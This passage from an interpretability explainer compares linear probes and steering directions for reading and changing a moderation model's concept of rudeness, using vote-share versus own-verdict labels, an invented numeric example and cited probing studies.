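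The labels in that experiment were the correct answers, not the models' verdicts, so the experiment shows that a direction found with outside labels can influence a model's verdict. Supporters of training on vote shares hope for the same effect. But whether an answer is correct is a settled matter, and the models didn't have to predict other people's judgements.

A push that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a concept is often a poor one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions in three models, ranging from the mean difference (the average activation of positive examples minus that of negative ones) to directions that also correct for how activations vary within each class. The corrected directions were the best probes, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but directions closer to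 the mean difference changed the models' behaviour most. This held for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push so that it changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, measured by KL divergence. The best probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference for sentiment, but had only 21% to 64% of its effect for truthfulness. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will reach the right answer.

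To see why, suppose the first number in an activation is the concept plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But increasing the concept changes only the first number, so the best direction for a push is (1, 0). If the push follows the probe's direction instead, half of its squared length goes into changing the second number, which contains only noise.

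Vote shares don't divide comments into two classes, but the mean difference has a natural equivalent for them:

c = (1/n) Σ (p_i − p̄)(h_i − h̄)

Here p̄ and h̄ are the average vote share and the average activation. The vector c is the covariance between activations and vote shares. With labels of 0 and 1, c points in the same direction as the mean difference. An analyst can calculate c for the model's verdicts in the same way and test both c and w for each kind of label.

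### An invented example

Suppose the forum-moderating model stores its prediction of human verdicts in the first number of each activation and its own concept of rudeness in the second, both as log odds. The thousands of other numbers in the activation affect neither answer.

| Comment | Prediction of human verdicts | Own concept |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −2 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
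| E | 2 | 2 |

A probe trained on vote shares has weights (1, 0), and one trained on the model's verdicts has weights (0, 1). Comment C has no majority label because its votes are tied, so a majority-label probe trains only on the remaining comments. The two numbers are equal on those comments, so gradient descent from zero gives them equal weights, and the probe points along (1, 1).

A new comment, G, has values of 1 and −1. A 0.73 share of people would call it rude, but the model would call it rude with a probability of only 0.27. The vote-share probe outputs 0.73 and the own-verdict probe outputs 0.27. The majority-label probe outputs 0.50, which matches neither the people nor the model.

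For the third step, the analyst pushes the activation of comment C by a distance of 2 towards "not rude" along each direction.

| Direction of the push | Model's probability that C is rude | Model's estimate of the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Vote-share probe | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Own-verdict probe | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Majority-label probe | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Random direction | 0.95 | 0.50 |

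In this example, the vote-share probe has found the model's prediction of human verdicts, which has no effect on the model's own verdict. The majority-label probe predicts votes less well, but pushing along its direction changes the model's verdict more, because that direction mixes the prediction with the model's own concept. If another model's own concept is close to the human one, pushing along the vote-share direction should have the larger effect.

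### Possible outcomes

The table lists the main patterns an analyst might see in the third step, assuming that random directions have little effect at the same strength. "Verdict" means the model's answer about the comment, and "estimate" means its answer about how people would vote.

| Push along the vote-share direction changes | Push along the own-verdict direction changes | Most likely reading |
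|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate | Only the verdict | The model has two separate variables. Vote shares find its prediction of human verdicts, so a probe for its own concept needs its own verdicts as labels. |
| Both | Both | One variable may determine both answers, in which case vote shares are a suitable target. The directions may also just overlap. |
| Both | Only the verdict | The model's prediction of human verdicts is one of several influences on its own verdict. |
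| Only the estimate | Both | The model partly bases its estimate on its own verdict, as people do when they assume that others agree with them. |
| Neither | Only the verdict | The votes are readable at this layer but may not be used there. The analyst should try c and other layers before drawing this conclusion. |
| Neither | Neither | The test has failed. The layer may be wrong, the push too weak, or the concept may not lie along one direction. |

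If random directions change the answers as much as the probes' directions do, the push is too strong and is disrupting the model in general.

The fourth step adds a row for the majority-label probe to each comparison. An analyst who wants the model's own concept should prefer the type of human label, majority vote or vote distribution, that gives the direction with more influence on the verdict for the same side effect. If both directions have the same influence, collecting vote distributions didn't help find the model's concept, even if it improved the match with human votes.

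### Correlated features

A push can change a verdict by changing something that is only correlated with the concept. In the invented example, the covariance vector c for vote shares points along (1, 1) because the two variables rise together across the five comments. Pushing along c would lower the model's probability that C is rude from 0.95 to 0.83. An analyst could wrongly conclude from this drop that the model's verdict depends on its prediction of human verdicts.

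There is a trade-off between the two kinds of direction. The probe's weights separate correlated variables but may steer weakly, while c steers strongly but changes everything that goes along with the votes. One solution is to calculate c only from comments to which the model gives similar verdicts. In the example, any remaining relationship between votes and activations would then involve only the first number. Another is to remove from each push the part that changes the other probe's score. If u is the own-verdict probe's direction with length 1 and d is the push, the corrected push is

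d − (u·d)u

If this corrected push along the vote-share direction still changes the verdict, the effect doesn't depend on directly moving the own-verdict score at that layer. When the two directions are very similar, the little of d that remains may be mostly estimation error.

Tracing which computations contribute to a probe's score can also expose accompanying features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced part of a language model with an approximation built from more interpretable features. For each text, they identified the features that raised a probe's score and those that made the model's next word more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, they then removed features from each group and measured the effects on both the probe's score and the next word's likelihood.

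| Features removed | Toxicity score (102.5 before) | Next word changed | Truthfulness score (41.9 before) | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those contributing only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those contributing only to the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those contributing to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features that contribute only to the probe cut its score by more than half without changing any predicted next word. For truthfulness, features that contribute to both the probe and the next-word prediction matter more, and in Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the score.

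This doesn't mean that the model ignores toxicity when it judges toxicity, because it wasn't asked to judge anything and was only continuing the text. In one of the paper's examples, a report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with "removed". To apply the method to rudeness, an analyst would ask the model whether the comment is rude and trace the log odds of "yes" versus "no" instead. If features that contribute to the vote-share probe are absent from that trace, the vote share that the probe reads is probably irrelevant to the model's verdict.

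Much of the toxicity score came from two features in the first layer, one for strong expletives and slurs and one for insults about intelligence. Steering the model along such a probe's direction may mostly change whether the model detects offensive words. Palit and colleagues warn that correlated labels can lead a probe to capture style instead of the concept. An analyst can check for this with pairs of comments that separate style from concept, such as a polite comment that quotes a slur and an insult written in formal language.

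### When there may be no single concept

The test assumes that the model has one internal variable for rudeness and that this variable lies along one direction. Either assumption could be false. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe that treated the digits 0 to 9 as positions along a single line failed at every layer. Probes that gave each digit its own weights, or read the digit as an angle on a circle, succeeded. A weak result with one direction may therefore mean only that the model encodes the information in another form.

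A concept can also be made up of several parts. Reblitz-Richardson studied dilemmas that set two moral considerations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Each of the 15 types of dilemma had its own probe. On average, only about 12% of the squared length of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two considerations, compared with 4.4% for planes built from considerations that weren't part of the dilemma.

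Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself and concludes that the model represents moral tension, not a judgement it has already reached. If so, a contested comment might activate several considerations without the model settling on "rude" or "not rude" until someone asks. A probe for the model's own verdict could not then find one at the comment's last token.

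The evidence for this reading is limited. The probes learned to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so their labels contained no verdicts. The dilemmas were short narratives, while the texts for single considerations were plain statements, and according to the paper, this difference in style probably explains part of the remainder. Each dilemma probe had only about four test examples.

An analyst can look for a settled verdict by checking whether an own-verdict probe predicts behaviour it wasn't trained on. The belief study did this by having a simulated user challenge each model's answers three times. It first calculated how stable a probe's probability estimate for each statement was when the statement followed others that the model didn't reject. It then compared pairs of beliefs with similar initial probabilities. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's answers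 moved more for the less stable beliefs, although the difference was clearly above zero in only 11. The paper treats its probabilities as estimates based on the activations and doesn't assume that the model has a uniquely defined degree of belief.

To test whether a direction represents the model's concept of rudeness, an analyst can check whether it predicts and changes the model's verdict in several settings, such as answering a question, deleting a comment and writing a warning to the comment's author. If the direction affects deletions but not answers, the model may use different variables for the two tasks. The analyst could then say which variable drives deletions, but would have no basis for calling it the model's general concept of rudeness.
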